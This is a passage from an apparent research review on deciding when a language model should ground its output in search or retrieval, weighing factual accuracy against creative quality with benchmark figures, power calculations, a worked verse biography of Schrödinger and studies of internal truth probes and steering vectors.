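A much simpler gate that opened for every factual prompt and no creative ones would match the accuracy of constant grounding and the creative scores of no grounding, but it would ground 400 prompts instead of 240. Where the extra searches matter little, separating factual from creative text may therefore be more useful than predicting which facts the model lacks.

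### How many prompts are enough

Small creative losses are hard to detect because ratings vary so much. Suppose raters score two versions of each text, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of *s*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

number of prompts = 7.85 × (*s* / *d*)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a loss of 0.4 takes about 110 prompts, and a loss of 0.1 takes nearly 1,800. The gate in the invented table lowers average quality by 0.02, which would take about 44,000 prompts to detect.

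A shut gate leaves the text unchanged, so people only need to rate the texts for which the gate opened. On those texts, the loss is 0.4 points. If the gate falsely opens on 5% of creative prompts, the tester would run it on about 2,200 prompts to find 110 false openings, then ask people to rate only those pairs. This saves a great deal of work because the gate usually takes little compute to run.

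Preference tests need large samples too. If readers chose the grounded version 45% of the time instead of 50%, detecting the difference would take about 780 comparisons. Published tests are often smaller. *p-less Sampling* (2025), which studies a way of choosing tokens, compared one text per setting for each of 100 creative prompts. With 100 comparisons, an observed tie is consistent with a true preference from about 40% to 60%. EQ-Bench's creative writing test has 32 distinct prompts, and one comparison on each would widen that range to 33–67%. A finding of "no significant loss" from samples this small would not show that a gate protects creative writing.

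### Existing benchmarks

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine factual and creative prompts and score the grounding decision. The closest is still AR-Bench. Its test for factual requests includes requests for poems among the prompts that should keep the gate closed. The larger version of the combined probes, built on a 13-billion-parameter model, scored 91.04% on this test, compared with 64.85% for Self-RAG.

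That gives some evidence that a gate can separate the two kinds of request, but AR-Bench has no paired prompts that would rule out shortcuts. To test the resulting answers, Cheng and colleagues used six collections of factual questions and mathematics problems, but no creative writing.

Newer benchmarks cover other parts of the problem:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Creative prompts | Scores the grounding decision | Scores creative output |
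|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-Bench | 8,000 in each of four tests | Some | Yes | No |
| *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* | 400 multiple-choice questions | None | Yes | No |
| *Look It Up* | 1,071 factual questions | None | Yes | No |
| When2Tool, by Sun and colleagues | 18 task environments | None | Yes, for tools in general | No |
| OverSearchQA, from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | Answerable and unanswerable questions | None | Yes | No |

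An older experiment on a different kind of switch comes closer to the full output test. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a model to set its own *temperature*, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens. On a mixture of mathematics problems, story prompts and general instructions, the model learned to use low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories, and it outperformed every fixed temperature tested. A model can therefore learn to improve its output by adjusting its behaviour to these two kinds of task. But the experiment changed only the temperature and used no outside source of facts, and mathematics problems and story prompts are easy to tell apart by form.

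## What false and missed openings cost

A builder who weighs false openings against missed ones to set a threshold has to know how much harm each does. Most experiments that switch grounding on and off use only factual questions, but Miroyan and colleagues also tested everyday chat prompts, including creative ones. They put a model with web search in a chat service where users did not expect search, and a model without it in a service where users did expect it.

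### The cross-over test

The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, one of the strongest available in spring 2025. In Text Arena, the general chat service, users wrote their own prompts, read one reply from the model with search and one from the model without it, and voted for the better reply or a tie. The researchers removed citations from the search version's replies so that links would not influence the vote. In Search Arena, the version without search competed against the platform's search models.

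| Setting | Votes for search | Votes for no search | Ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (544 comparisons) | 143 | 156 | 245 | 0.244 |
| Search-oriented chat (315 comparisons) | 126 | 90 | 99 | 0.009 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if voters had no real preference. Both values match one-sided tests, which count gaps in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.49 and 0.017, which doesn't change the conclusions.

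In general chat, search won 48% of the votes that were not ties. With 299 such votes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 54%, so the test rules out a large loss from search but not a moderate one.

Preferences also varied by kind of prompt, which the average doesn't show. In general chat, users preferred the search version for factual lookups (p = 0.012) and leaned towards the version without search for text processing, such as translating or rephrasing (p = 0.077). Layout may explain part of the text-processing result, because 74% of those replies used headings or lists without search, compared with 56% with search. With eight categories compared, one p-value of 0.012 could be due to chance, but factual lookups also showed the clearest advantage for search in Search Arena.

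The result in search-oriented chat probably understates how much Gemini lost by not searching, because many of its opponents were weaker models. With search, Gemini averaged a 66.7% win rate on the platform, the highest of any model. Without search, it won 42% of non-tied votes, or 44% if each tie counts as half a win. That suggests a loss of 22 to 25 percentage points, although the two versions did not face exactly the same opponents.

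Some of this loss may have come from missing citations rather than missing facts. The version without search had no web results to cite, and users across Search Arena tended to prefer replies with more citations. Citations that did not support the claim beside them were almost as popular as ones that did.

### What the creative ties mean

Miroyan and colleagues found many ties on creative prompts and interpreted them as showing no significant difference between the versions. This is reassuring only if the search version searched. They do not report how often it did, and Gemini can answer without using its search tool. When it did not search, both replies came from the same model without search results, so a tie would be unsurprising.

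Web searches seem to be uncommon in everyday chatbot use. Amani and colleagues collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched the web in 6.1% of turns, and the others did so in 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of these conversations date from years when search was rarer, so current rates are higher. Search was most common for topics such as travel, weather and shopping, and least common for programming, mathematics and language. The logs don't include Gemini, but based on these rates, it plausibly seldom searched before writing a poem.

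Even a serious harm could go unnoticed in these conditions. Suppose the model searched on 10% of creative prompts, and the version with search lost 70% of the non-tied votes on them. If the votes on the other 90% split evenly, the version without search would win 52% of non-tied votes overall. Detecting a preference that small would take about 4,900 non-tied votes. If a fifth of the 544 prompts were creative, as in an earlier sample from Text Arena, and 45% of the votes on them were ties, the test had only about 60 non-tied votes on creative prompts.

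The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that users of a general chat service lose little when a model has a search tool and decides when to use it. The system it tested already had a gate, so to measure the harm from a false opening, the researchers would have had to force a search on every creative prompt.

The same researchers got a less favourable result from an automatic test. Turning search on raised Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to about 90%, but lowered their scores on ArenaHard-v2, a set of difficult prompts from Text Arena. A language model judged the ArenaHard replies. There are no separate scores for creative prompts, so the drop could come from problem-solving, creative writing or both.

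Asked on their conference poster whether search should always be on, Miroyan and colleagues answer, "Search usually won't hurt and may improve non-search settings". They are more cautious in their paper, where they write that "blindly augmenting models with search is not always optimal". The paper's wording seems the better summary, given the ArenaHard result.

### What a missed opening costs

When a factual question is beyond a model's knowledge, the model can do much worse if it doesn't search. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) measured this effect on questions that require looking up entries in the official list of dangerous goods. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models a search tool for French trivia. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* used multiple-choice questions about news from 17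 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. In that study, declining to answer counts as an error in the accuracy figures.

| Questions | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| French trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% |
| Recent news | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
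| Recent news | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |

These gains are large partly because the questions cover facts the models are unlikely to know, so an average prompt might not gain as much. The loss from a missed opening also depends on how well the model can use search. With the same search tool, Qwen gained 32 points on the trivia questions and Llama only 12, possibly because Qwen wrote better search queries.

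A model that already knows most of the answers loses less from a missed opening. In the dangerous-goods study, search added only 5.6 percentage points to Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy and multiplied its running cost by 538. A shipping company might still pay that to avoid mislabelling a container, but few people would pay it to answer trivia questions.

A model that decides for itself when to search can miss much of the possible gain. In Wu and colleagues' web search tests, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a search tool for describing people, places and things but never used it. It scored 0.70, the same as with no tool, and 0.83 when it was forced to search every time.

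### How often assistants fail to search

The news questions also give miss rates, because a model that could not have seen the news should nearly always search. The table shows what three commercial models did when search was available.

| Outcome | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 91.5% | 90.0% | 20.4% |
| Did not search, answered correctly | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22.0% |
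| Did not search, declined to answer | 2.0% | 3.5% | 47.1% |
| Did not search, answered wrongly | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok failed to search on about one question in ten, but this led to a wrong answer on only one in a hundred. Mistral Small failed to search on about four in five, and on most of those it declined to answer, even though it had a tool that could have found the answer. Declining does less harm than a fluent wrong answer because the user can see that the answer is missing.

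Most of GPT-5 mini's and Grok's misses were on questions without a time cue. GPT-5 mini failed to search on 18% of these questions and 2% of those with a cue, while Grok failed on 23% and 1%. People often leave out the date when asking about recent events, so the higher rates may be closer to those in ordinary use.

The multiple-choice format probably makes missed openings look less harmful than they are, because a model that skips the search can still guess by elimination. In an open conversation, it would have to produce the answer without options to choose from.

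The rates come from one run per question on models released in 2025. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its record of Gemini's searches was faulty and it could not verify Claude's. Newer assistants may miss less often, since Amani and colleagues found that the share of prompts leading to a search rose over time on all four platforms they studied.

### When searching makes factual answers worse

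A needless search can also make an answer worse. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, always searching worsened 56 of 500 answers, most of which were already good without it. It improved far more answers than it worsened, so always searching still beat never searching on these items, but a good gate could avoid the 56 worse answers.

Search can do more harm when the task requires an estimate instead of a fact. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested four models, with and without web search, on estimating statistics about subjects such as pay, health and personality. The version with search did better in only 39.8% of comparisons (p = 0.009). Search raised the median error by 140% for a Claude Sonnet model and 77% for a Gemini Pro model. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to benefit, but its improvement was not statistically significant. The experiment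 used only 25 questions from each dataset, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

The effect of search also varied between models on the donated prompts in the study by Amani and colleagues. On prompts where the model had chosen to search, access to search raised Grok 4.3's average factuality score from 3.30 to 3.81 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's relevance score fell from 3.85 to 3.72, and its factuality score also fell, as mentioned earlier. But small changes in these scores deserve little weight, because when three people rated the factuality of 30 replies, their agreement was barely better than chance (weighted kappa of 0.005).

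### Questions that have no answer

A search cannot answer a question that has no answer, so searching for one is a clear case of a false opening. Researchers at Apple and Duke University tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using a set of 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions are of three kinds:

- The answer is unknown, as in "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
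- The question assumes something false, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- The question leaves out necessary information, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

The correct response to the unanswerable questions is to abstain, which can mean saying that nobody knows, pointing out the mistake in the question or asking what the user meant. The researchers matched them with answerable questions of similar length and subject, such as "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" Nine models answered the whole set without search, then again with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

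With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. However, the nine models' individual abstention rates without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the fall was about 6 points instead of 7.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, caused much of that fall. It abstained correctly 60.8% of the time without search and only 27.5% of the time with it. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly. On this evidence, search greatly improves most models' answers and slightly worsens their abstention, but it can make a weak model much less cautious.

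Search discourages abstention partly because few web pages say that a question has no answer. A search about tigers' eggs may return several pages about tiger reproduction, none of which mentions that tigers don't lay eggs. For unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents contained any sign that the question could not be answered. In a test, six models correctly abstained 16–20% of the time when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when all of it suggested that the question could not be answered.

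Telling the six models that they could decline to answer was enough to recover the loss. It raised correct abstention with search from 50.2% to 60.2%, compared with about 52% without search or the new instruction, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. The instruction might also have improved abstention without search, but the result suggests that a builder should try better instructions before training a gate to prevent this kind of error.

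### Tokens per correctness

The over-searching study also introduces *tokens per correctness*, a measure of how much computation a system uses for each correct response:

tokens per correctness = total cost of all responses / number of correct responses

cost of one response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The weights of 0.25 and 500 reflect typical prices for reading text and running a search, relative to the price of writing a token.

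Suppose a model answers ten questions, searching once for each, and reads 1,200 tokens and writes 200 per response. If a token read counts as a quarter of a token written and a search counts as 500, each response uses 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000 tokens. If eight responses are correct, the model uses 10,000/8 = 1,250 tokens per correct response. Without search, it reads 40 tokens and writes 200, so each response uses 200 + 10 = 210. If five are correct, it uses 2,100/5 = 420 tokens per correct response. By this measure, the model is about three times as efficient without search, although it gives three fewer correct responses.

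In the study, average tokens per correctness doubled with search, from 382 to 765, and rose for every model. Yet eight of the nine models gave more correct responses with search. A builder who relied on this measure alone would leave the gate shut too often.

The number of extra tokens per additional correct response is more useful for setting a gate. In the example above, search uses 7,900 extra tokens and produces three more correct responses, or about 2,600 tokens for each. The same calculation with the study's results gives about 9,500 for GPT-4o-mini and about 1,100 for Mistral-Small-24B. Tokens per correctness does not show this difference directly.

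Extra searches also become less useful. As the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions rose most with the first search and stopped improving at about seven, while correct abstention kept falling and the cost kept rising. A gate that only decides whether to start searching would not prevent this, so the system also needs a rule for when to stop.

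None of the 1,188 questions is a request for creative writing. The study shows the harm needless searching does when the correct response is to admit ignorance, but a request for a poem has no equivalent correct response.

### Reducing hallucination and creativity

Banerjee and colleagues expected that methods for reducing hallucination would also reduce creativity. They tested three on small and medium-sized models:

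- *Chain of Verification*: the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- *Decoding by Contrasting Layers*: at each token, the system subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the network from those of the last layer, which favours what the model worked out in its later layers.
- *Retrieval*: the system adds three passages to the prompt.

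Only retrieval counts as grounding.

The researchers measured *divergent creativity*, the ability to produce different or unusual ideas, on two sets of tasks. One has 199 programming problems, which become harder as the test forbids more techniques. A solution's score is the share of its techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions, so a program with four techniques, one of them new, scores 0.25. The other set has 250 story prompts, each with 7 to 39 requirements. A story scores higher the less it repeats sequences of two, three and four words. The table shows the approximate change relative to the same model without the method.

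| Method | Programming problems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Up to 12.5% higher for the smallest Llama model, 2–4% higher for two others, little change for Mistral 7B | 2–8% higher |
| Contrasting layers | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | 2–8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on *convergent creativity*, which measures whether the output is correct or coherent and meets the requirements.

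The results for verification show that a model can check its facts without making its writing less varied. The researchers suggest that asking questions leads the model to explore more options. They did not test which part of the procedure produced this effect, so a second draft without fact-checking might have worked as well. The loss from contrasting layers may be specific to that method, since the early layers it subtracts seem to contribute to creativity.

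The finding that retrieval changed little is almost no evidence about creative writing, because it comes only from the programming problems, and the document collection was a poor match even for those. The problems are framed as short narratives, while the collection held tutorials, documentation and code. The researchers suggest that the retrieved passages lacked the ideas needed to solve the problems, but they did not measure how relevant the passages were.

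The measures also have little to do with quality. The programming score does not require the program to work, so a strange technique counts as creative even if it fails. A list of unrelated facts would get a high story score because it repeats few phrases. If retrieval had put encyclopaedia facts into the stories, this score might well have gone up as the stories got worse.

*REAL Sampling* (2024) tests story quality more directly, though again without an outside source. The method changes how a model picks its next token to make the text more factual and more varied. The researchers gave a model three short stories and the first two sentences of a fourth, and had it finish the fourth with and without the method. GPT-3.5 compared 500 pairs of endings and found the two versions about equally good, but it is a weak judge of fiction by today's standards and may have missed small differences.

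### Retrieval in stories and poems

Measuring the harm from a false opening directly would require retrieving passages for a story or poem and comparing the result with an ungrounded version. Some research that appears to do this uses factual tasks. *RAT*, for example, tests retrieval on "creative writing", but the tasks are to write a survey of research on retrieval, describe the life of the novelist Jin Yong, and summarise the American Civil War in chronological order. These tasks are long and open-ended, but a good response to any of them has to be true. If retrieval improves the responses, that shows how much a missed opening harms factual prose.

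The nearest evidence comes from experiment design, which involves some invention. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) tested seven models on designing experiments with and without search. Search did not improve the designs on the whole, and in some cases it slightly improved the details but weakened the overall plan. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of what the benchmark calls "redline" errors rose from 7.67% to 14.00% with search. The researchers think that unfiltered search results compete with the model's own reasoning. Something similar might happen in fiction, since accurate details could also disrupt a story's overall plan, though a story, unlike an experiment, doesn't have to work in the real world.

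Retrieval could also help a writer. In the earlier study of research ideas, using different sets of papers could widen the range of ideas. Stories might benefit in the same way, especially since models without retrieval so often reuse lighthouses and characters called Elias. Some creative prompts also depend on facts. One prompt in Search Arena is for a witty review of the TV show *Big Brother*, which would be hard to write well without knowing what happened in it.

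Missed openings are the better documented error. In several independent experiments, search produced large gains on factual questions, and most of the experiments had reference answers to check against. False openings on factual prompts also do measurable harm, but the losses are usually smaller and vary more between models. Part of the difference may arise because researchers often pick questions that a model is likely to need help with.

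Grounding has not been shown to damage creative writing, though the concern is reasonable. Search lowered scores on difficult general prompts, and one method of reducing hallucination made stories slightly less varied. But neither result isolates the effect of retrieved text on a story or poem, and the ties in general chat may come mostly from replies written without a search. A story tool's threshold of 0.8 assumes that a false opening does four times as much harm as a missed one, and these experiments give no reason to prefer that ratio to any other.

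## Requests that are factual and creative at once

The thresholds and penalties in the earlier sections treat each request as either needing outside facts or not. A verse biography of a scientist needs those facts in some lines, but they may make other lines worse, so a single switch for the whole request could be wrong for some lines whether it is on or off. Historical novels, satire and role-play with real people raise the same problem.

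### A verse biography, line by line

Suppose a user asks for a short biography in verse of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, and a model drafts these six lines. The draft is made up for this example and contains one plain mistake.

| Line | What it claims | Should it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Vienna, eighteen eighty-seven: Erwin takes the stage." | He was born in Vienna in 1887. | Yes, and it is. |
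| "The winter stars lean down to read the sums upon his page." | Nothing that anyone could check. | No, this is free invention. |
| "'My waves can sing,' he tells his wife as Zürich fills with snow." | He lived in Zürich with his wife, and said these words to her. | The first claim should be true, and is. The quotation is ambiguous. |
| "He locks a cat inside a box and will not let it go." | He shut a cat in a box. | Ambiguous. The cat belonged to a thought experiment. |
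| "In 'thirty-four the Nobel comes, with Dirac at his side." | He shared the Nobel Prize with Paul Dirac in 1934. | Yes, but the year was 1933. |
| "Then Dublin keeps him seventeen years, the Liffey for his guide." | He lived in Dublin for 17 years, and a river guided him. | The first claim should be true, and is. The second is invention. |

The third and sixth lines each combine a checkable claim with something invented, so even switching external knowledge on or off sentence by sentence would be too coarse.

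The quotation is ambiguous because someone reading the poem for fun will take it as a flourish, but a pupil might copy it into an essay. *HAD* (2025), which classifies hallucinations, excludes creative fiction from its definition of fabrication, but also has a category for unverified claims or quotes about real people and things. The line about singing waves fits both descriptions. The cat is easier to handle, since "He dreams a cat inside a box" would be accurate and still fit the metre.

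### What each kind of gate would do

A prompt-level gate trained on genre labels would probably stay closed because the request is for a poem, and the wrong year would remain. If the gate opened, the system would fetch a biography and the model could copy 1933 from it. But the biography would also be in the prompt while the model wrote about the stars and the Liffey, and an instruction to use only the supplied text would forbid both. Opening the gate is probably better for this poem, since the wrong year is a definite error and nobody has measured how much retrieved text harms the other lines.

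A token-level gate could in principle open for the dates and close for the stars. It would have to open just after "'thirty-" in the fifth line, where a database entry could make "three" more likely than "four". This would work because both years fit the metre. If the line ended with "'thirty-four" to rhyme with an earlier "door", the correct year would spoil the rhyme, and the model could not go back to change "door". Existing gates also respond to the wrong things. Engram's gate opens for stock phrases as well as names, so it might well open for "takes the stage".

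The third option is to let the model write unaided and check the draft afterwards. A second step lists the claims, picks out those meant to be true, looks them up and has the model rewrite any line that fails. The poem has six such claims: the birthplace, the birth year, the home in Zürich, the shared prize, its year and the time in Dublin. If each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all six would be right in only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of drafts, so the check would often find an error. It would leave the stars unchanged, and the model could rewrite a whole couplet to keep the rhyme.

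Checking takes longer, and the user can't safely read the poem until the check finishes. Checking also corrects facts without supplying new material. If the model knew little about an obscure scientist, the draft might be so vague that it contained almost nothing to check, and retrieving a biography first would be more useful.

### When the user wants a false statement

Factual errors can spoil even pure fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) gives examples from stories that language models wrote: a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone, and a doctor measures blood pressure with a stethoscope and reads the result from its display. These examples don't show how often such errors happen. *REAL Sampling* says hallucination in creative writing is usually not serious, which is more plausible for the very short stories it tested than for a historical novel.

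Details in historical fiction should be possible for the period, but they don't have to be true. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) applies this standard to simulated characters in the late Iron Age. One character mentioned the Atuatuci, a real tribe documented by Julius Caesar but absent from the supplied background. The paper treats this as plausible expansion of the story, and cautions that the tribe's existence does not make the character's words historical evidence. A checker that labeled details only "true" or "false" would reject most of a novel's plot, so it needs at least three labels: recorded fact, invention that fits the period, and anachronism.

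Grounding can correct an object or a date but is less likely to fix the voice. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting alone did not produce convincing period writing. Models have since become much better at this. According to *Chronologic* (2026), when GPT-6 writes as if in 1884, a judge usually dates the result to within four years. The model still exaggerates the ways old prose differs from modern norms, and giving it more facts about 1884 would not obviously correct that.

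Satire needs fact and invention in the same sentence. "The mayor has announced a tax on rain" is false on purpose, but the joke works only if the mayor has been raising taxes. A good system would look up the mayor's policies and keep the invented rain tax. A checker that compared every claim with the news would flag the rain tax as an error.

In role-play, the user may want the model to express a character's mistaken beliefs. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should show no knowledge of DNA and should accept the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of the time thought carried light. Retrieving a modern physics article would spoil the performance, but retrieving Darwin's letters might improve it. The system therefore has to choose a source that suits the character, which a gate that only decides whether to search can't do.

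### Whether models represent a passage as fiction

Gating would be easier if the model's internal state showed which statements were fiction. Several studies have trained probes on internal states to look for related signals.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of five kinds, including ordinary facts and facts within fictional worlds, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on either of these two kinds also worked well on the other. The model therefore appears to represent truth in fiction and truth in the world in partly similar ways, so a gate that used this signal could treat a correct statement about Frodo as a fact about the world. The researchers also found signals specific to single kinds of statement, but these separate true from false statements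 within a kind rather than fiction from fact.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes a model's internal truth scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Darwin. When a prompt described the character, the model identified itself as that character every time, but its truth scores changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 examples per character shifted the scores for the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended those beliefs 14% of the time. With more intensive character training, the shift grew to 0.12 and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

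In ordinary role-play, then, a probe might still classify statements that the aether exists as false. That would help a checker find false statements, but the checker would also need a signal that the user had asked for Darwin's beliefs.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less stable signal. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. In Gemma 3 27B, the factuality signal reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. The signal changed much less after two science fiction stories, each explicitly requested.

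The two studies may not contradict each other. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the signal on statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues measured it on the model's own yes-or-no answers, where the role has more opportunity to affect it. Together they suggest that a truth probe is safer to use after an open request for fiction than during a long role-play, but two stories are little evidence that it can be trusted in creative writing.

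Fiction earlier in a prompt can also disturb later factual judgements. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after presenting 100 fictional statements, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. The median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities it had previously accepted, and 34% of the true word definitions. A verse biography also mixes fact with invention, so a model may become less reliable about the facts as it writes one. However, a list of bare statements is a more artificial context than a poem.

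When the researchers retrained their probes with fictional statements labelled as true, the probes' classifications changed for less than 8% of true statements. This is weaker evidence of a stable internal signal than it seems, because the researchers changed the probes' training data and did not measure the model's state after it had read the fictional list.

A model may also fail to use a signal that it has. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models often recognised that a paragraph described an invented concept when asked directly. When given a multiple-choice question about the same concept, they were much less likely to choose the option saying that it did not exist. Someone building a gate would therefore have to ask the model explicitly whether the concept is invented, or train a probe to detect this.

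### Shared parts for invention and error

The study by Glazer and colleagues bears on whether a model can have separate factual and creative modes at all. They tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in four steps:

1. They divided each model into small parts. Each attention head was one part, and so was each quarter of an MLP block, a component that processes one token at a time.
2. They disabled one part at a time by replacing its output with that part's average output, and measured how far creativity scores fell on two story-writing tests.
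3. They ranked the parts on each test, averaged the two ranks and kept the top ten.
4. They disabled each of those ten while the model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions, then did the same with 200 randomly chosen parts.

Disabling several of the ten parts raised accuracy by much more than disabling random parts did. With one attention head disabled, for example, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. The gains did not come from shorter answers, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

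This is good evidence that some parts contribute to both stories and errors, but it doesn't show that creative parts generally do. Glazer and colleagues highlight only the parts whose gains stood out from those of random parts. The random parts are also a lenient comparison, since most of them probably have little effect on anything. A stricter comparison would have used parts chosen for a strong effect on some other ability.

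A second experiment adjusted the whole model instead of one part. The researchers used the 50 pairs of story prompts described earlier to record the model's average internal state for the straightforward stories and for the more original ones. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's state to push it towards originality or subtract to push it away.

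When steering changed from the strongest push away from originality to the strongest push towards it, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 50.0% to 33.8% in the other. The surprise score, the study's sentence-by-sentence measure of originality, rose from 0.039 to 0.057 in the first model and from 0.058 to 0.083 in the second. Compared with no steering, the strongest push away from originality raised accuracy by 4 or 5 points and lowered the surprise score by about a quarter.

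Steering towards originality at three quarters of the maximum strength lowered accuracy by 3 points in one model and 7 in the other, yet surprise scores were slightly lower than without steering. So a model can evidently become less accurate without becoming more original.

The researchers built a second vector from the difference between wrong and right answers to 500 trivia questions and compared its direction with that of the creativity vector. Their cosine similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Squaring these figures shows that roughly half of each vector's squared length lies along the other (55% in Qwen and 48% in Llama).

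As a control, they compared the creativity vector with a vector for positive and negative sentiment. The similarity was −0.07 in Llama, as we would expect for unrelated traits, but −0.46 in Qwen. Because creativity in Qwen is also substantially related to sentiment, the Llama result is more convincing.

These findings give builders some reason to treat factual and creative requests differently, because a setting that suits one can harm the other. Glazer and colleagues suggest *conditional routing*, in which the model uses different internal processes for different types of request. But the overlap is a reason for caution with mixed requests. Turning down the shared parts throughout the Schrödinger poem might correct the Nobel year but also make the description of the stars duller.

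The experiments tested only parametric knowledge, so their results apply more to switching a model's internal mode than to grounding. A retrieved article could supply the year 1933 without disabling anything that helps with metaphors.

### A dial for factuality

A user could instead choose how factual a response should be on a continuous scale. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with prose biographies in *Factuality on Demand*. The user sets a target, such as 90%, and the response succeeds if at least that share of its factual claims agrees with Wikipedia.

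They first tried putting the target in the prompt, with the instruction "Output information that you deem 90% confident". They then fine-tuned the model to follow such targets. To make the training examples, they had the model write a biography, split it into single facts and rate its own confidence in each one. They deleted the least certain facts until the rest met the target, then had GPT-4 join the remaining facts into a paragraph. This produced 3,302 examples from 450 people. The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met each target.

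| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that asking frontier models to be more factual does not reliably work. However, they report results only for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence about current leading models. The drop from 5.5% to 3.8% amounts to about three biographies, too few to show that the instruction made matters worse.

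Training clearly helped at the strictest target, but the accuracy control is badly calibrated. Any biography that is 100% correct also meets the 80% target, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%. Even with the 100% target, about three quarters of the biographies contained an error.

A dial also suits mixed requests poorly, because a single percentage can't specify that the dates should be exact while details about the stars can be invented. Five of the six checkable claims in the Schrödinger poem are right, which is 83%, so the poem would meet an 80% target even with the wrong Nobel year. A stricter setting might delete the prize altogether, because the training method removes doubtful facts but does not look up correct ones.

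### Control over each claim

He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, give a model a list of claims and require it to write a text faithful to them. In the stricter version of the task, the text must include every claim and add no others. None of the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this perfectly in more than 30% of its responses. Leaving out a claim also counts as a failure, so not all the failed responses contained invented claims.

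Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score on the strict tasks from 69.1% to 91.0%. The researchers also used the trained model in a system that drafts claims, checks them and writes the final answer. On questions about people's birthplaces, the share of correct facts rose from 65.9% to 86.0%. Of these results, this is the closest to checking a poem after drafting it, but birthplaces are much easier to isolate than claims in verse.

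One of their tasks is a biography of Schrödinger. A counterfactual version replaces him with Oscar Wilde in both the instruction and the claims, so the model has to describe Wilde as a pioneer of quantum mechanics. The same method could serve satire or alternative history, where the text should follow the user's premises whether or not they are true. He and colleagues also point out that metaphors are not provable claims, so a checker of this kind could ignore the leaning stars, though it would probably still flag the invented quotation.

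For a request that is wholly factual or wholly creative, a single switch takes less computation and is probably good enough. Controlling each claim separately suits mixed requests better, but the system must then judge whether the writer means a particular claim to be true, and none of these studies tested that judgement in poems or stories. A builder could reduce the checking by giving the prompt-level gate a third setting for mixed requests and checking individual claims only there. If 50 of 1,000 requests were mixed and each response had six claims to check, the system would check 300 claims instead of the 6,000 it would check across all responses.

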